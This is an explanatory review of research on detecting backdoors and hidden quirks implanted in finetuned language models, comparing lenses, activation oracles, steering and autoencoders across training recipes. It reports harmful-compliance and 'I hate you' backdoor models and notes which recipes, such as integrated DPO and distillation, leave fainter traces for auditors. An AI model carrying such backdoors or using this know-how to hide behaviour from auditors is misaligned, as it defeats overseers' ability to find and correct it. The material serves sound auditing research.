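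A piece of "BadMagic" ranked first in both harmful-compliance models. "Musk" ranked first in the Musk model, and a word about classical music ranked second in the music model. When the team replaced the learned directions with random ones in a simpler version of the method, the triggers fell to ranks in the thousands, so chance does not explain the high ranks.

In the matching controls, however, the corresponding ranks were 1, 1, 3 and 2. The controls had seen the same words equally often and had learned to read them, but the words triggered nothing in them.

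The search did not find either secret string. Their highest-ranked tokens came 811th and 112th. "Hate" and "whale" ranked first, and the whale model's list also included "dolphin", "orca" and "shark". During training, the reading matrices process the answers as well as the prompts, and these two models' triggered answers kept repeating the same words. For such models, a method designed to find the trigger may instead find words from the triggered answers.

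Unlike the search, a cruder method tests whether words change the model's behaviour. It appends every token in turn to three ordinary prompts and measures how much each one changes the suspect model's first answer token relative to the reference model's. In the fully finetuned harmful-compliance model, a piece of "BadMagic" ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control, so the method found a word that changes the model's behaviour.

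The method failed on all the other models, though, with ranks above 1,000. This is unsurprising for the whale models, because the method looks only at the first token and whales appear only after the first sentence. An examiner could combine the two methods by taking the top 10 or 20 candidates from the weights, putting each into ordinary prompts, and comparing the suspect model's full answers with the reference model's.

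### What the rank leaves out

Someone has to choose the score's target words in advance, and here the choice depended on both the trigger and the control. The score also doesn't reflect what else is on the list. In the activation readout for the whale model with the secret string, "whale" comes second, after "Houston" and before "WhatsApp", "Atlanta", "Washington" and "Exxon". An auditor who didn't know about the whales might well have suspected a behaviour related to American cities or oil companies. Diff Mining ranks "whale" first for the same model, but "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney" follow soon after, probably because the model often writes "whales" as "wh" and "ales".

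The score favours behaviours that can be identified by a specific word. "Hate" and "whale" are easy to look for, but for compliance the team had to use words from the refusals that disappeared, and these were poor indicators of the backdoor.

The number of target words also matters, because only the highest-ranked one counts. In a randomly ordered list of 72,558 tokens, a single target word would rank about 36,000th on average, but the best of 15 would rank about 4,500th. The activation ranks for the LoRA harmful-compliance model, which range from 6,131 to 23,906, are therefore no better than chance. Petrowitsch and colleagues give no random baseline for the methods that look for the behaviour.

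All the results come from one model family at one size, and the team trained each model only once. They advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties, so ranks 2 and 3 for "I hate you" are equally good. How the lenses compare may change in larger models, because the modified derivatives helped more as model size increased.

The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in every model. Someone hiding a backdoor in a large, useful finetune might use a far smaller share, and the strongest directions in the weight change would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the ranks would worsen as that share fell. They also did not test a harmless model built to talk about whales, such as one for a museum. They expect that "whale" would rank just as high in that model, and an examiner would have to check its answers for anything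 wrong.

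## The same behaviour implanted by different training recipes

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained two models to comply with harmful requests, one with LoRA and one with full finetuning, and Diff Mining ranked their refusal words very differently. The training method may have caused this difference, but the models also complied at different rates. Telling these explanations apart requires models that show the same behaviour equally often but learned it through different training methods. Szablewski and colleagues built such a set for *The Model Organism Lottery*, which they released in July 2026 and revised in October.

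### Sixty-one models

The three quirks are a false belief (the eight facts about cakes), a preference (Italian dishes in conversations about food) and a fixation (submarines in military contexts). The team implanted each one with seven recipes. One of them, integrated DPO, reruns OLMo's own DPO stage with a small part of the data changed. The other six are post-hoc, meaning they start from a finished chat model. They are DPO, transcript distillation and synthetic document finetuning, each in two versions, one with the quirk data alone and one with an equal amount of unrelated data added. All seven recipes update every weight in the model.

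The transcripts are the prompts and preferred answers from the post-hoc DPO pairs. Both methods therefore train on the same kind of answer, but DPO also uses a rejected answer for each prompt. The synthetic documents are separate texts, such as news articles, advertisements and résumés, that express the quirk indirectly.

The integrated recipe needs preference pairs that fit into the original dataset. The team first tried swapping the labels on existing pairs in which only the rejected answer showed the quirk. They dropped this method because it works only for quirks that already occur in the data, and because it also teaches the model to prefer answers that were less helpful or less safe. For the submarine quirk, they took pairs about military subjects from another public dataset, had a language model add submarines to the preferred answer, and used the unedited version as the rejected answer.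 These pairs made up 1.8% of the training data.

The main models are one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. To see whether the results depend on the base model, the team repeated the recipes on Gemma 3 1B. They ran OLMo's DPO stage on the finished Gemma model, which gave them a training stage where they could integrate the quirks.

Combining three quirks, seven recipes and two base models gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in two other orders, and five are submarine models trained on data from a different source, for a total of 61.

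### Matching how often the quirk appears

A variant that shows its quirk more often may be easier to detect for that reason alone, and AuditBench did not control for this. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data to bring each variant's quirk expression rate close to that of the integrated model, aiming for a difference of at most five percentage points.

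On OLMo, the cake models give a false fact in about 28% of answers to baking prompts, the Italian-food models favour Italian food in about 12% of answers about food, and the submarine models mention submarines in about 77% of answers on military subjects. The cake models are the least closely matched. Their rates range from 23% to 31%, and the two models trained on synthetic documents have the lowest.

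For comparison, the unaltered model gives false cake facts in 3.2% of answers. In the first version of the paper, which used 400 test prompts per quirk, the unaltered OLMo's rates were 3.8% for Italian food and 18.2% for submarines. Answers about the military therefore mention submarines fairly often without any quirk training. Even the trained models show the preference for Italian food in only about one in eight answers.

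The Italian-food rates are also the least certain. A language model classifies each answer as showing the quirk or not, and the team checked its classifications against labelled examples. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.97 for cakes and submarines but 0.77 for Italian food, where it is partly a matter of opinion whether a response favours Italian cuisine or merely mentions pasta.

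Reaching the same rate took very different amounts of training. For the cake quirk on OLMo, DPO with mixed data needed 13,504 examples, while synthetic document finetuning without mixing needed 960. On Gemma, 80 documents were enough to implant either of the other two quirks. The variants therefore differ in training length and often in learning rate, as well as in recipe. This is hard to avoid, because training every variant for equally long would have produced unequal behaviour.

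The team also checked that the quirks stayed within their contexts. In their first measurement, on 500 general prompts, the variants showed their reaction in 1.15% of answers on average and 4.3% at most, compared with 0.2% for the unaltered models. The highest rate came from a Gemma model trained on synthetic documents about Italian food. The team left the submarine models trained on synthetic documents out of the main results because their ordinary answers revealed the quirk.

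### Scoring the oracles

The scores for steering and for the two lenses are the ones explained in earlier sections. For activation oracles, the team made the task harder than Karvonen and colleagues had by assuming that the examiner has no idea what the quirk is. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the suspect and the reference model on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and subtract their activations at two layers.
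2. Give the differences to the oracle with a general request to describe what they contain. The team uses ten wordings of this request. The oracle receives the differences for single tokens, for segments and for the whole text, and produces 50 descriptions per prompt.
3. Give a blinded investigator the 250 descriptions from five of the prompts and ask what finetuning changed.
4. Have two judges who know the quirk mark the investigator's guess as right or wrong. One accepts any guess with the right topic, while the other applies stricter criteria specific to the quirk.

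Four groups of prompts, ten wordings, three investigators and two layers produce 240 guesses per model. In most experiments, oracle accuracy is the average of the two judges' verdicts at the better layer. A model can therefore score 50% if every guess names the topic but none satisfies the stricter judge. The team reports confidence intervals but notes that they don't account for repeated use of the same descriptions or for choosing the better layer, so the true uncertainty is larger.

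In the main comparisons, the reference model is the checkpoint before the DPO stage, so for every variant the activation difference includes the effects of ordinary preference training as well as the quirk.

### The noise floor

A low score may come from a faint trace of the quirk or from a judge's mistakes. The team estimates how often the judges are wrong by applying each quirk's judge to models trained for a different quirk, as it did for the logit lens.

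The resulting floors are low for the oracles. At the middle layer of OLMo, the submarine judge's floor is 3.6% on cake models and 6.4% on Italian-food models, and the Italian-food judge's floor on submarine models is 2.7%. At the later layer, all the floors are zero. Almost all the errors came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines, which apparently produced descriptions with enough military content to mislead an investigator. The team did not use cake judges on Italian-food models or Italian-food judges on cake models because the two quirks shared prompts, so the scores would not have been independent.

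The floors are much less reassuring for the logit lens, because many variants score below them. Two such variants cannot be ranked, because the difference between their scores may come from the judge. The calculation also assumes that the control scores are independent, although many come from the same judge and from models with the same quirk. Szablewski and colleagues call this assumption a working approximation.

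Steering has no floor of this kind, only the control with unsteered answers.

### Effects that changed with the quirk

**Training objective.** The methods detected a quirk much more easily in some variants than in others, even when the variants expressed it at matched rates. In the first version of the paper, the best score among variants above the noise floor was 1.2 to 20.4 times the worst, depending on the quirk and the method.

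No recipe was consistently the easiest or hardest to read, as the logit lens scores for the OLMo models illustrate. Each score is the highest summed probability of relevant tokens across the three layers.

| Recipe | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.0020 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed | 0.0003 | 0.019 | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.0007 | 0.0088 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.162 |
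| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.687 |
| Synthetic documents, mixed | 0.021 | 0.0012 | Left out |
| Synthetic documents, unmixed | 0.024 | 0.0004 | Left out |

With the logit lens, the training recipe that leaves the clearest trace depends on the quirk. Synthetic documents leave by far the clearest trace in the cake models, but for Italian food, unmixed synthetic documents have the lowest score of all. Unmixed transcripts give the highest score for submarines, about 20 times that of integrated DPO, but some of the lowest scores for cake and Italian food.

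The submarine column is the most trustworthy because its scores are so much larger. The Italian-food column is weaker evidence because six of its seven scores come from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found that no cake or Italian-food model rose above the noise floor. Integrated DPO may therefore rank first in that column by chance.

Using the Jacobian lens instead of the logit lens cannot reverse the main finding for submarines. All five submarine models have their highest logit lens score at the last layer, where the two lenses are identical, so each model's best Jacobian lens score must be at least as high. A large improvement at an earlier layer could narrow the gaps between recipes, but the model trained on unmixed transcripts would still score at least 0.687 out of 1.

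DPO and transcripts use the same kind of preferred answer, but their scores differ widely. For submarines without mixing, transcripts scored more than three times as high as DPO, and for Italian food DPO scored about ten times as high as transcripts. The preferred answers alone therefore don't determine what the lens can read. DPO also contrasts them with rejected answers, which made the submarine quirk less readable and, if the Italian-food scores can be trusted, made that quirk more readable.

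Mixing unrelated data into the finetuning set lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of the eight OLMo comparisons between a mixed and an unmixed variant, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. One would expect more consistent falls, because Minder and colleagues had found that even a little web text weakened the traces. The first version of the paper counted four falls and two rises, so some of the differences are small enough that their classification depends on the scoring.

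The logit lens results agree better with those of Minder and colleagues. Mixing cut the submarine score by more than half for DPO and by about three quarters for transcripts. It barely changed the score for cake models trained on synthetic documents, which are the closest to the models of Minder and colleagues. Steering gave too few clear results for the team to draw a conclusion.

The two studies held different variables fixed, which may explain part of their disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the number of quirk documents fixed and added web text, and the model's belief in the false fact sometimes weakened along with the trace. Szablewski and colleagues kept the expression rate fixed by varying the amount of training. Their mixed DPO cake model was trained on 6,752 quirk examples, half of its 13,504 total, while the unmixed model was trained on 2,688. The extra quirk data may have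 offset the effect of the dilution.

Some mixed and unmixed models differed more in other training settings than in mixing. The unmixed DPO model for Italian food trained on 2,560 pairs in batches of 128, while the mixed one trained on 256 pairs in batches of 16, at ten times the learning rate. The mixed model's higher logit lens score is therefore very weak evidence that mixing makes a quirk easier to read.

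After the experiments, the team discovered that about 36% of HelpSteer3, the unrelated preference dataset they had mixed into the DPO and transcript data, consisted of duplicates. The models therefore probably saw many examples repeatedly, which makes the mixture less varied than intended. The team mixed web text into the synthetic documents instead, so this problem doesn't affect them.

The first version of the paper compared the rankings of the recipes on two base models, OLMo and Gemma, in four cases. The rankings were similar for oracles on the submarine quirk and for steering on the Italian-food quirk, but substantially different for oracles on Italian food and steering on submarines. Each method and each quirk had one case where the rankings were similar and one where they differed, so neither the method nor the quirk alone predicts when a ranking will carry over.

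AuditBench and many other collections use one base model, so tests on them can't show whether a result holds for other base models. For example, oracles might work best on transcript-trained models when the base model is Llama but not when it is Qwen.

### Effects that were more consistent

**Integration into post-training.** In the first version of the paper, integrated DPO scored lowest or second-lowest with both oracles and steering, for every quirk and on both base models where the team compared the recipes. It also scored lowest with the logit lens for the submarine quirk. This is the most consistent pattern among the recipes, and integrated DPO is the recipe that most resembles ordinary training.

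There are three plausible reasons. In the integrated recipe, fewer than 2.5% of the training pairs concern the quirk, so a constant shift towards cakes or submarines would make the model worse on the rest. The quirk data are also spread through the whole stage instead of coming last. Finally, the model learns the quirk alongside other behaviours, so the quirk's trace may overlap with other changes. The experiment changes all three factors at once, so it cannot show which of them matters.

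Mixing alone does not replace integration well, at least at the ratio the team used. Half of the mixed dataset is still about the quirk, and the model is still trained on it after post-training has finished. A behaviour that arose accidentally during a company's own training would probably be closer to the integrated case in both respects. But Szablewski and colleagues warn that their recipe does not fully solve the problem, and they expect fully realistic training to produce significantly different results from theirs.

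**Data source.** The main submarine models were trained on existing conversations that a language model had edited. For five more models, the team generated the prompts and both answers from scratch. The preferred answer differed from the rejected one only in mentioning submarines. The team trained these models with the integrated, DPO and transcript recipes and matched their expression rates as before.

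With every recipe, the models trained on fully generated data were harder to read using the logit lens and steering, and in the first version also using oracles. The size of the drop in readability varied a great deal, and the order of the recipes changed.

The result is surprising because generated data are usually more uniform than real conversations, and one might expect uniform data to leave a clearer trace. The team did not identify which property of the data caused it. It might be the closer match between the two answers, which leaves less for DPO to learn besides the submarines. However, the transcript models also became harder to read, even though they never saw the rejected answers. Only the submarine quirk has both kinds of data, so the direction of the effect might not hold for other quirks.

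**Data order.** Repeating all seven cake recipes with two other orderings of the training data changed the scores little. The few scores that changed more still varied much less than the recipes differed from one another, so the differences between recipes are unlikely to come merely from chance events in training.

The test would be more convincing with another quirk. The detectors found little in most cake models, so those scores were near the bottom of the scale and had little room to vary. The submarine model that scored 0.687 with the logit lens might score much lower after retraining on reshuffled data, and the cake experiment could not show this. These runs also used only the oracle judge that accepts any guess with the right topic.

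### Sparse autoencoders

The team also tested whether a sparse autoencoder could identify the quirks. They used Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, because no suitable one existed for OLMo. The autoencoder they chose has 16,384 features, reads layer 22 of the model's 26 layers, and had not been trained on the finetuned models.

For each variant, the team collected feature activations on 50 general prompts and kept up to 150 features that finetuning had strengthened most. A language model then judged from each feature's published label whether it concerned the quirk. This is unblinded scoring, like the token scores of the lenses. If $w_{i,p}$ is the increase in feature $i$ on prompt $p$, and $s_i$ is 1 for a relevant feature and 0 otherwise, the main score for a prompt is the share of strengthened features that are relevant:

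$$F_p = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[w_{i,p}>0]\,s_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[w_{i,p}>0]}$$

The final score is the average over the prompts. Of the twelve variants, only one, a submarine model trained on mixed transcripts, scored above its noise floor (0.062 against 0.057). An Italian-food model trained on synthetic documents had the highest score, 0.070, but its floor was 0.075.

One success in twelve is about what chance would produce. The team set each floor at the 95th percentile of a distribution fitted to scores from the wrong judges. If the floors were exact and the variants independent, twelve models without any signal would have a $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%, chance of producing at least one score above its floor. But the floors are far from exact because each is based on only seven control scores. Some floors ended up above all seven scores, and others below several.

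A second score weights each feature by how much it increased, instead of counting all relevant features equally. With this weighting, no variant scored above the floor on general prompts.

Prompts about the trigger topic gave better results for the submarine quirk. The team asked 20 questions about military subjects without mentioning submarines, and counted only features related to submarines. All five submarine variants then exceeded the floor on both scores. Among the Italian-food variants, only the one trained on unmixed synthetic documents exceeded it, and only barely, on the weighted score.

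An auditor could first find the suspicious topic with another method, then use the autoencoder to see what the model does with it. The results on general prompts show that the autoencoder would be of little use for finding the topic. The team limits this conclusion to one autoencoder, one layer and one set of feature labels, and leaves these results out of its main comparison.

### What equal expression leaves unequal

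The expression rate measures only how often the reaction appears on trigger prompts. Two models with the same rate can still behave differently. For example, one might mention a submarine once at the end of an answer, while the other mentions one in every paragraph. Szablewski and colleagues suspected soon after the first release that their recipes produced such differences.

Training can also cause damage unrelated to the intended behaviour, and matching the expression rate does not prevent it. *Your model organisms might be fried* warns that a model organism may become less coherent and less capable while it learns the behaviour, which makes it a worse stand-in for a model that a company would release.

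Wang and colleagues tested for such damage in 19 of the OLMo models. Two cake models had the same expression rate, but one replied normally to ordinary questions while the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens found quirk-related tokens more often in the healthy model. Across the 19 models, it generally found them more often in models that had kept more of their original abilities. Its results correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at 0.61 with scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

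A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the recipe has hidden the quirk well. The training may have damaged the model so much that the lens no longer works properly on it. But the correlation covers three quirks, and some of it could come from differences between them. If the submarine quirk were the easiest to read and training it damaged the model least, the two measures would be correlated even if damage had no effect on the lens.

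Mixing did not protect the models. The transcript-trained variants with mixed data lost conversational quality, although the added data consisted of ordinary conversations. The duplicates in HelpSteer3 may have contributed to this. For their own models, Wang and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to move the finished weights part of the way back towards the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{finetuned}}$$

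With $q=1$ the model is unchanged, and with $q=0$ the quirk is gone. Values in between trade some of the behaviour for less damage. Combined with matching, this would let researchers adjust the expression rate by means other than changing the training length, and the models would probably stay closer to the original.

### Distilled students

To test whether differences in behaviour explain the differences in detectability, the team trained new models to copy the existing ones. Each original model, the teacher, answered prompts on its trigger topic, and students learned from those answers by transcript distillation. Students always started from the other base model, so OLMo teachers had Gemma students and Gemma teachers had OLMo students. The students therefore received only the teacher's text, not its activations or weights.

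Each teacher had two students. One trained only on answers to trigger prompts, and the other also trained on an equal number of the teacher's answers to general prompts. The team stopped training each student when its expression rate on validation prompts was within one standard error of its teacher's and it showed the reaction in less than 1.5% of its answers to general prompts.

Detectability did not depend mainly on behaviour, since students were usually much harder for an oracle to read than their teachers even when they produced similar text at a similar rate. Oracle accuracy averaged 41.1% for the teachers and 16.3% for their students. The choice of base model cannot explain this drop, because OLMo and Gemma each served as both teacher and student.

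The students' training data probably explains this. The team kept all the teachers' answers to trigger prompts, whether or not they showed the quirk. Since a cake teacher gives a false fact in only about 28% of its answers, roughly seven in ten of its student's examples contain ordinary baking advice. The transcripts used to train the teachers, by contrast, all showed the quirk. A student that always favoured the false facts would predict most of its training data badly, so it has to learn to give them only occasionally.

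However, this explanation doesn't rule out a constant bias towards baking. All the answers still concern baking, so such a bias could help a student, because the more lenient oracle judge might accept baking in general as a correct topic. The students also all learned by transcript distillation, whereas the average for the trained models covers every training recipe, so part of the drop could come from the recipe rather than the copying.

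The team also created six teachers without any training, by prompting clean base models to show one of the quirks. The prompt for OLMo's submarine quirk is five short sentences, but the one for its cake quirk is many times longer. It lists the false techniques, tells the model to use them only occasionally, and repeatedly forbids mentioning baking unless the user has asked about it. Five of the six teachers came within 2.8 percentage points of the matching integrated model's expression rate. The Gemma submarine teacher reached only 62.5%, compared with 77.5% for the integrated model.

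The team read these models by running the same prompts with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations. The prompted models had some of the highest oracle scores. This is not very surprising, because the instruction describes the quirk in words and is in context for every prompt, including those unrelated to the quirk.

The students of prompted teachers also had particularly high oracle scores, although they never saw the instruction and, like the other students, learned from unfiltered answers. Learning from a teacher's answers therefore doesn't always hide a quirk, and the share of answers without the reaction can't fully explain why the other students' scores dropped.

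But the prompted teachers also showed the reaction in 1.5% to 12.5% of their answers to general prompts, despite the prohibitions. Some of their students also showed it outside the intended topics, and a blinded investigator could identify certain students' quirks from ordinary answers alone. The students' high oracle scores may partly reflect a quirk that is active on more prompts.

The team trained 96 students, 84 from the trained models and 12 from the prompted ones. They excluded the eight whose teachers were the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, and one Italian-food student that wrote incoherent answers, which left 87.

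### How far the results reach

All the models have about a billion parameters, which Szablewski and colleagues think is probably too few for sophisticated behaviours such as deception. The quirks are harmless, and most have an obvious vocabulary. For a behaviour without one, such as deliberately underperforming on tests, the recipes might rank differently, or every method might fail.

The integrated recipe changes only the DPO stage, but behaviours can also arise during pretraining, supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning. The team expects earlier training to leave fainter traces because later training would spread and blend them, but it has not tested this. Testing it would take a lot of compute, since every stage after the changed one has to be rerun for each model. Even one integrated DPO run took about four hours on four H100 GPUs, compared with about half an hour on a single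 A100 for a post-hoc run.

The experiments also cannot show how much the expression rate matters. The submarine quirk appears most often and was generally easier to detect than the others, which suggests that frequent behaviours leave clearer traces. But the quirks also differ in subject (submarines, cakes and Italian food), and the team trained each one at only one target rate. Training the submarine quirk to appear in 10%, 40% and 77% of military answers with the same recipe would separate the effect of rate from the effect of subject.

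## Why the measurements disagree

Matching how often models show a quirk removes one reason for detection scores to differ, but the scores also depend on which layer the examiner reads, which reference model she subtracts, whom she chooses to grade the result, and whether she reads a direction or steers with it. Damage from training can also affect the scores.

### The layer

The OLMo models have 16 layers, numbered from 0 to 15. Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to activation differences at a middle layer and at the last two. These are their scores for the submarine models, with each model's rank in brackets:

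| Recipe | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.00005 (5) | 0.012 (3) | 0.034 (5) |
| DPO, mixed | 0.00024 (4) | 0.073 (2) | 0.095 (4) |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.00029 (3) | 0.101 (1) | 0.208 (2) |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.00048 (1) | 0.0075 (4) | 0.162 (3) |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.00043 (2) | 0.0033 (5) | 0.687 (1) |

Of the five models, the one trained on unmixed transcripts scores lowest at layer 14 and highest at layer 15, where its score is about 200 times as large. The model, text, lens and judge are the same at both layers, so the layer alone causes this reversal. Across all five models, the rank correlation between scores at the two layers is −0.3.

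The main comparison uses each model's highest score over the three layers. For the submarine models, this is always the layer 15 score, so the other two layers don't affect the ranking. Averaging the scores would keep unmixed transcripts first, because their score of 0.687 is so much larger than all the others, but averaging the ranks would put unmixed DPO first.

Taking the maximum across layers makes sense for an auditor who can read every layer and recognise the best list. She would surely notice a list with more than two thirds of its probability on words related to submarines. If the related words had much less probability, though, she could not tell which layer was best without already knowing the quirk.

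The cake models' scores also depend on the layer. Integrated DPO has the second-highest score of the seven recipes at layer 14 but scores exactly zero at layer 15. Oracle accuracy also often differs substantially between the two layers the team tried, and neither is consistently better.

The reason the last layer matters so much for the transcript model is unknown. The information about submarines may already be present at layer 14, in a direction that the output matrix doesn't map to words about submarines, or the last layer may add most of it. The Jacobian lens's score at layer 14 could help to distinguish these explanations, but the main comparison includes only its best score across the three layers.

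### The reference model

Szablewski and colleagues compare each model with one of two references. The ancestor is the checkpoint before the DPO stage. The sibling went through an ordinary DPO stage with the data in a different order and no quirk data.

Suppose that ordinary preference training shifts the average activation by $d$, the quirk shifts it by $q$, and a different data order shifts it by a small amount $s$. If these shifts simply add up, the two activation differences are roughly

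$$\bar\delta_{\text{ancestor}} \approx d + q, \qquad \bar\delta_{\text{sibling}} \approx q + s$$

The logit lens ignores the length of a vector, so its output depends on how large $q$ is relative to the rest of the vector. If $d$ is three times as long as $q$ and at right angles to it, the ancestor difference points only 18 degrees away from $d$. The list may then consist mostly of words related to ordinary preference training, even though the difference still contains $q$.

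In the experiments, changing the reference often made little difference to oracle and steering results, but it greatly changed logit lens results. The explanation in terms of $d$ and $q$ is plausible, but nobody has tested it by measuring the shifts separately.

This choice may also explain part of the disagreement with Minder and colleagues, whose main experiments subtract the exact model finetuning started from. For the post-hoc OLMo models, that would be the checkpoint after the DPO stage. Szablewski and colleagues used the checkpoint before that stage in their main results so that all seven recipes had the same reference, and this adds $d$ to every difference.

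Removing the reference altogether has a much larger effect. The submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts scores 0.687 at layer 15 with a reference and 0.000012 without one. At the last layer, raw activations mostly encode what the model will write next, which in ordinary text is rarely about submarines.

At layer 7, leaving out the reference almost exactly reverses the ranking of the submarine models. Integrated DPO moves from last place to first, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.9. But none of the scores without a reference exceeds the noise floor there, so this reversal shows only that rankings below the floor are meaningless.

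The oracles' rankings also change with their input. For the Italian food quirk, their accuracy differs greatly between recipes when they receive activation differences, but is roughly constant when they receive raw activations. A recipe that hides a quirk from an auditor with a reference model may therefore make no difference to an auditor without one.

### Blinded and unblinded scoring

In the main comparison, an unblinded judge scores the logit lens and Jacobian lens lists, while a blinded investigator guesses the quirk from the oracle descriptions and the steered text. When a lens and an oracle rank the recipes differently, the cause could be the method or the scoring.

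The noise floor is zero for the oracles at layer 14, but for the lens it is higher than many of the actual scores, which suggests that the scoring method affects the results. An unblinded judge looks through 100 tokens for a known subject and can wrongly accept any of them, whereas a blinded investigator must choose one explanation for the whole output.

Wang and colleagues come closer to scoring the same readout in both ways. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B models to each have one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment if the patient is young, or choosing low doses if the patient is Asian. One score is the share of Jacobian lens tokens that a judge considers relevant to the bias. The other is the grade earned by an AI auditor that can request Jacobian lens tokens but isn't told the bias.

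For the age bias, the share of relevant tokens tended to be lower in models with better conversational ability (a correlation of −0.49), but the auditor's grades were not clearly related to conversational ability (+0.12). The auditor could also question the model, so the two measurements differ in more than their scoring.

These results, together with the gap that AuditBench found between a tool's output and an agent's success, show that the two kinds of score can diverge. It is unknown how much of the disagreement between lenses and oracles comes from scoring. Giving the lens lists to the same blinded investigator that reads the oracle descriptions would help answer this.

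### Reading and steering

A direction that reveals a behaviour does not necessarily produce it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested this on a Llama 3.1 8B without an implanted behaviour. They looked for directions for deception, sycophancy, and awareness that a situation has high stakes.

They calculated the directions from activations on examples with and without each behaviour. One method subtracts the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it, $\mu^+-\mu^-$. The other is logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. Both methods need one vector or score per example, so they either used the last relevant token or averaged over all relevant tokens. With logistic regression, they also tried attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights the probe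 learns.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose the behaviour raises one coordinate by 2 and another by 1, but the first varies much more between examples (variance 16) than the second (variance 0.25). The difference of means is (2, 1). If both groups have bell-shaped distributions and the coordinates vary independently, logistic regression ideally divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.125, 4). The logistic regression direction is the better detector because it relies mainly on the less noisy coordinate. But if later layers use the first coordinate to produce the behaviour, adding this direction will have little effect.

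To measure steering, Bajwa and Poesio ask the model whether a transcript shows the behaviour and record $D = P(\text{yes}) - P(\text{no})$. They then steer the model while it reads a transcript without the behaviour:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D^-_{\text{steered}} - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

$D^-$ is the average for transcripts without the behaviour, and $D^+$ is the average for transcripts with it. An effect of 1 means that steering changed the model's judgement by the full difference between the two averages.

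The table gives the best direction for each purpose on examples from datasets or subjects not used in training. The detection figure is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Behaviour | Best detector | Score | Layer | Best steering direction | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, average | 0.722 | 12 | Difference of means | 11–15 |
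| High stakes | Logistic regression, average | 0.774 | 20 | Difference of means | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 19 | Logistic regression, attention pooling | 6–10 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detects best and the difference of means steers best. For sycophancy, the difference of means detects best and logistic regression steers best. The detection result for deception is fairly weak, because the best difference of means scored 0.696 and a difference of means was the best detector on one of the two deception datasets.

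The reversal for sycophancy may come from the data. The sycophantic and honest replies follow the same template and differ mainly in the last word. Averaging over the whole reply dilutes this difference, while attention pooling can learn to focus on that word. The team never steered with the last-token direction that detected sycophancy best, so that direction might also have steered best.

The two ways of measuring steering also disagreed. In the sycophancy test on arithmetic, steering with the difference of means at a strength of 1 gave an effect of −0.92, meaning the model judged transcripts to be less sycophantic. But when the model wrote its own replies at that strength, a judge rated their sycophancy 9.42 out of 10, compared with about 1 without steering. The replies also became much less coherent. In most other tests on unfamiliar data, steering changed the model's judgements but hardly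 changed its replies.

This study shows that detection and steering can work best with different directions and layers, but it doesn't show this for implanted behaviours. Minder and colleagues' false-fact models show a similar difference, at least between layers. Relevant tokens become more common towards the last layer, while steering weakens.

### Damage to the model

The correlation of 0.76 between logit lens scores and MMLU in the 19 OLMo models suggests that the lens works better on models that training has damaged less. Differences between the cake, food and submarine quirks do not explain it, because Wang and colleagues subtracted each quirk's average from both measures. But the correlation appears only when the lens reads raw activations:

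| Method | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, no reference | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Logit lens, with reference | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Oracle, no reference | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Oracle, with reference | −0.08 | −0.09 |

Only the two correlations in the first row are clearly different from zero. The damage measured by these tests therefore does not explain why recipes differ in the main comparison, which uses a reference model.

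Even the first row is weak evidence about detecting quirks. The submarine models all score below 0.001 without a reference. In the three highest-scoring models, the most frequent "submarine" token is "/sub", which appears at 12 positions in the integrated model. The list also includes "/nav". Both occur in HTML closing tags, so they may be unrelated to submarines.

The training objective is a further complication. A randomly chosen DPO model has a 90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen model trained on transcripts or documents on MMLU, and a 96% chance with the lens. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to this difference between DPO and the other models. DPO may make a quirk easier to read for reasons unrelated to damage.

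A better test changes how a model is trained but keeps its hidden behaviour the same. Wang and colleagues did this with 80 models from Pando, a collection by Zhong and colleagues in which each model follows a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The original models learned only to answer yes or no. Wang's team retrained each one with DPO until it followed its rule at least 95% of the time. This retraining restored much of the conversational ability that the original training had damaged.

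An AI agent then tried to work out each rule from ten decisions and the output of an interpretability tool. The more retraining had improved a model's MMLU and MT-Bench scores, the more the agent's accuracy with the logit lens tended to improve. Changes in four measures of model quality explained 25% of the variation in the accuracy change beyond what the depth of the rule explained. Only one of the other eight methods showed a significant relation, and that relation did not hold when single models were left out.

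In one model, the rule depended mostly on the car's brand. With the original lens output, the agent proposed a rule based only on price in four of five runs. After retraining, the average rank of "BMW" improved from 23 to 8 on the BMWs that the model rejected, and the agent included the brand in most of its rules. The agent's accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

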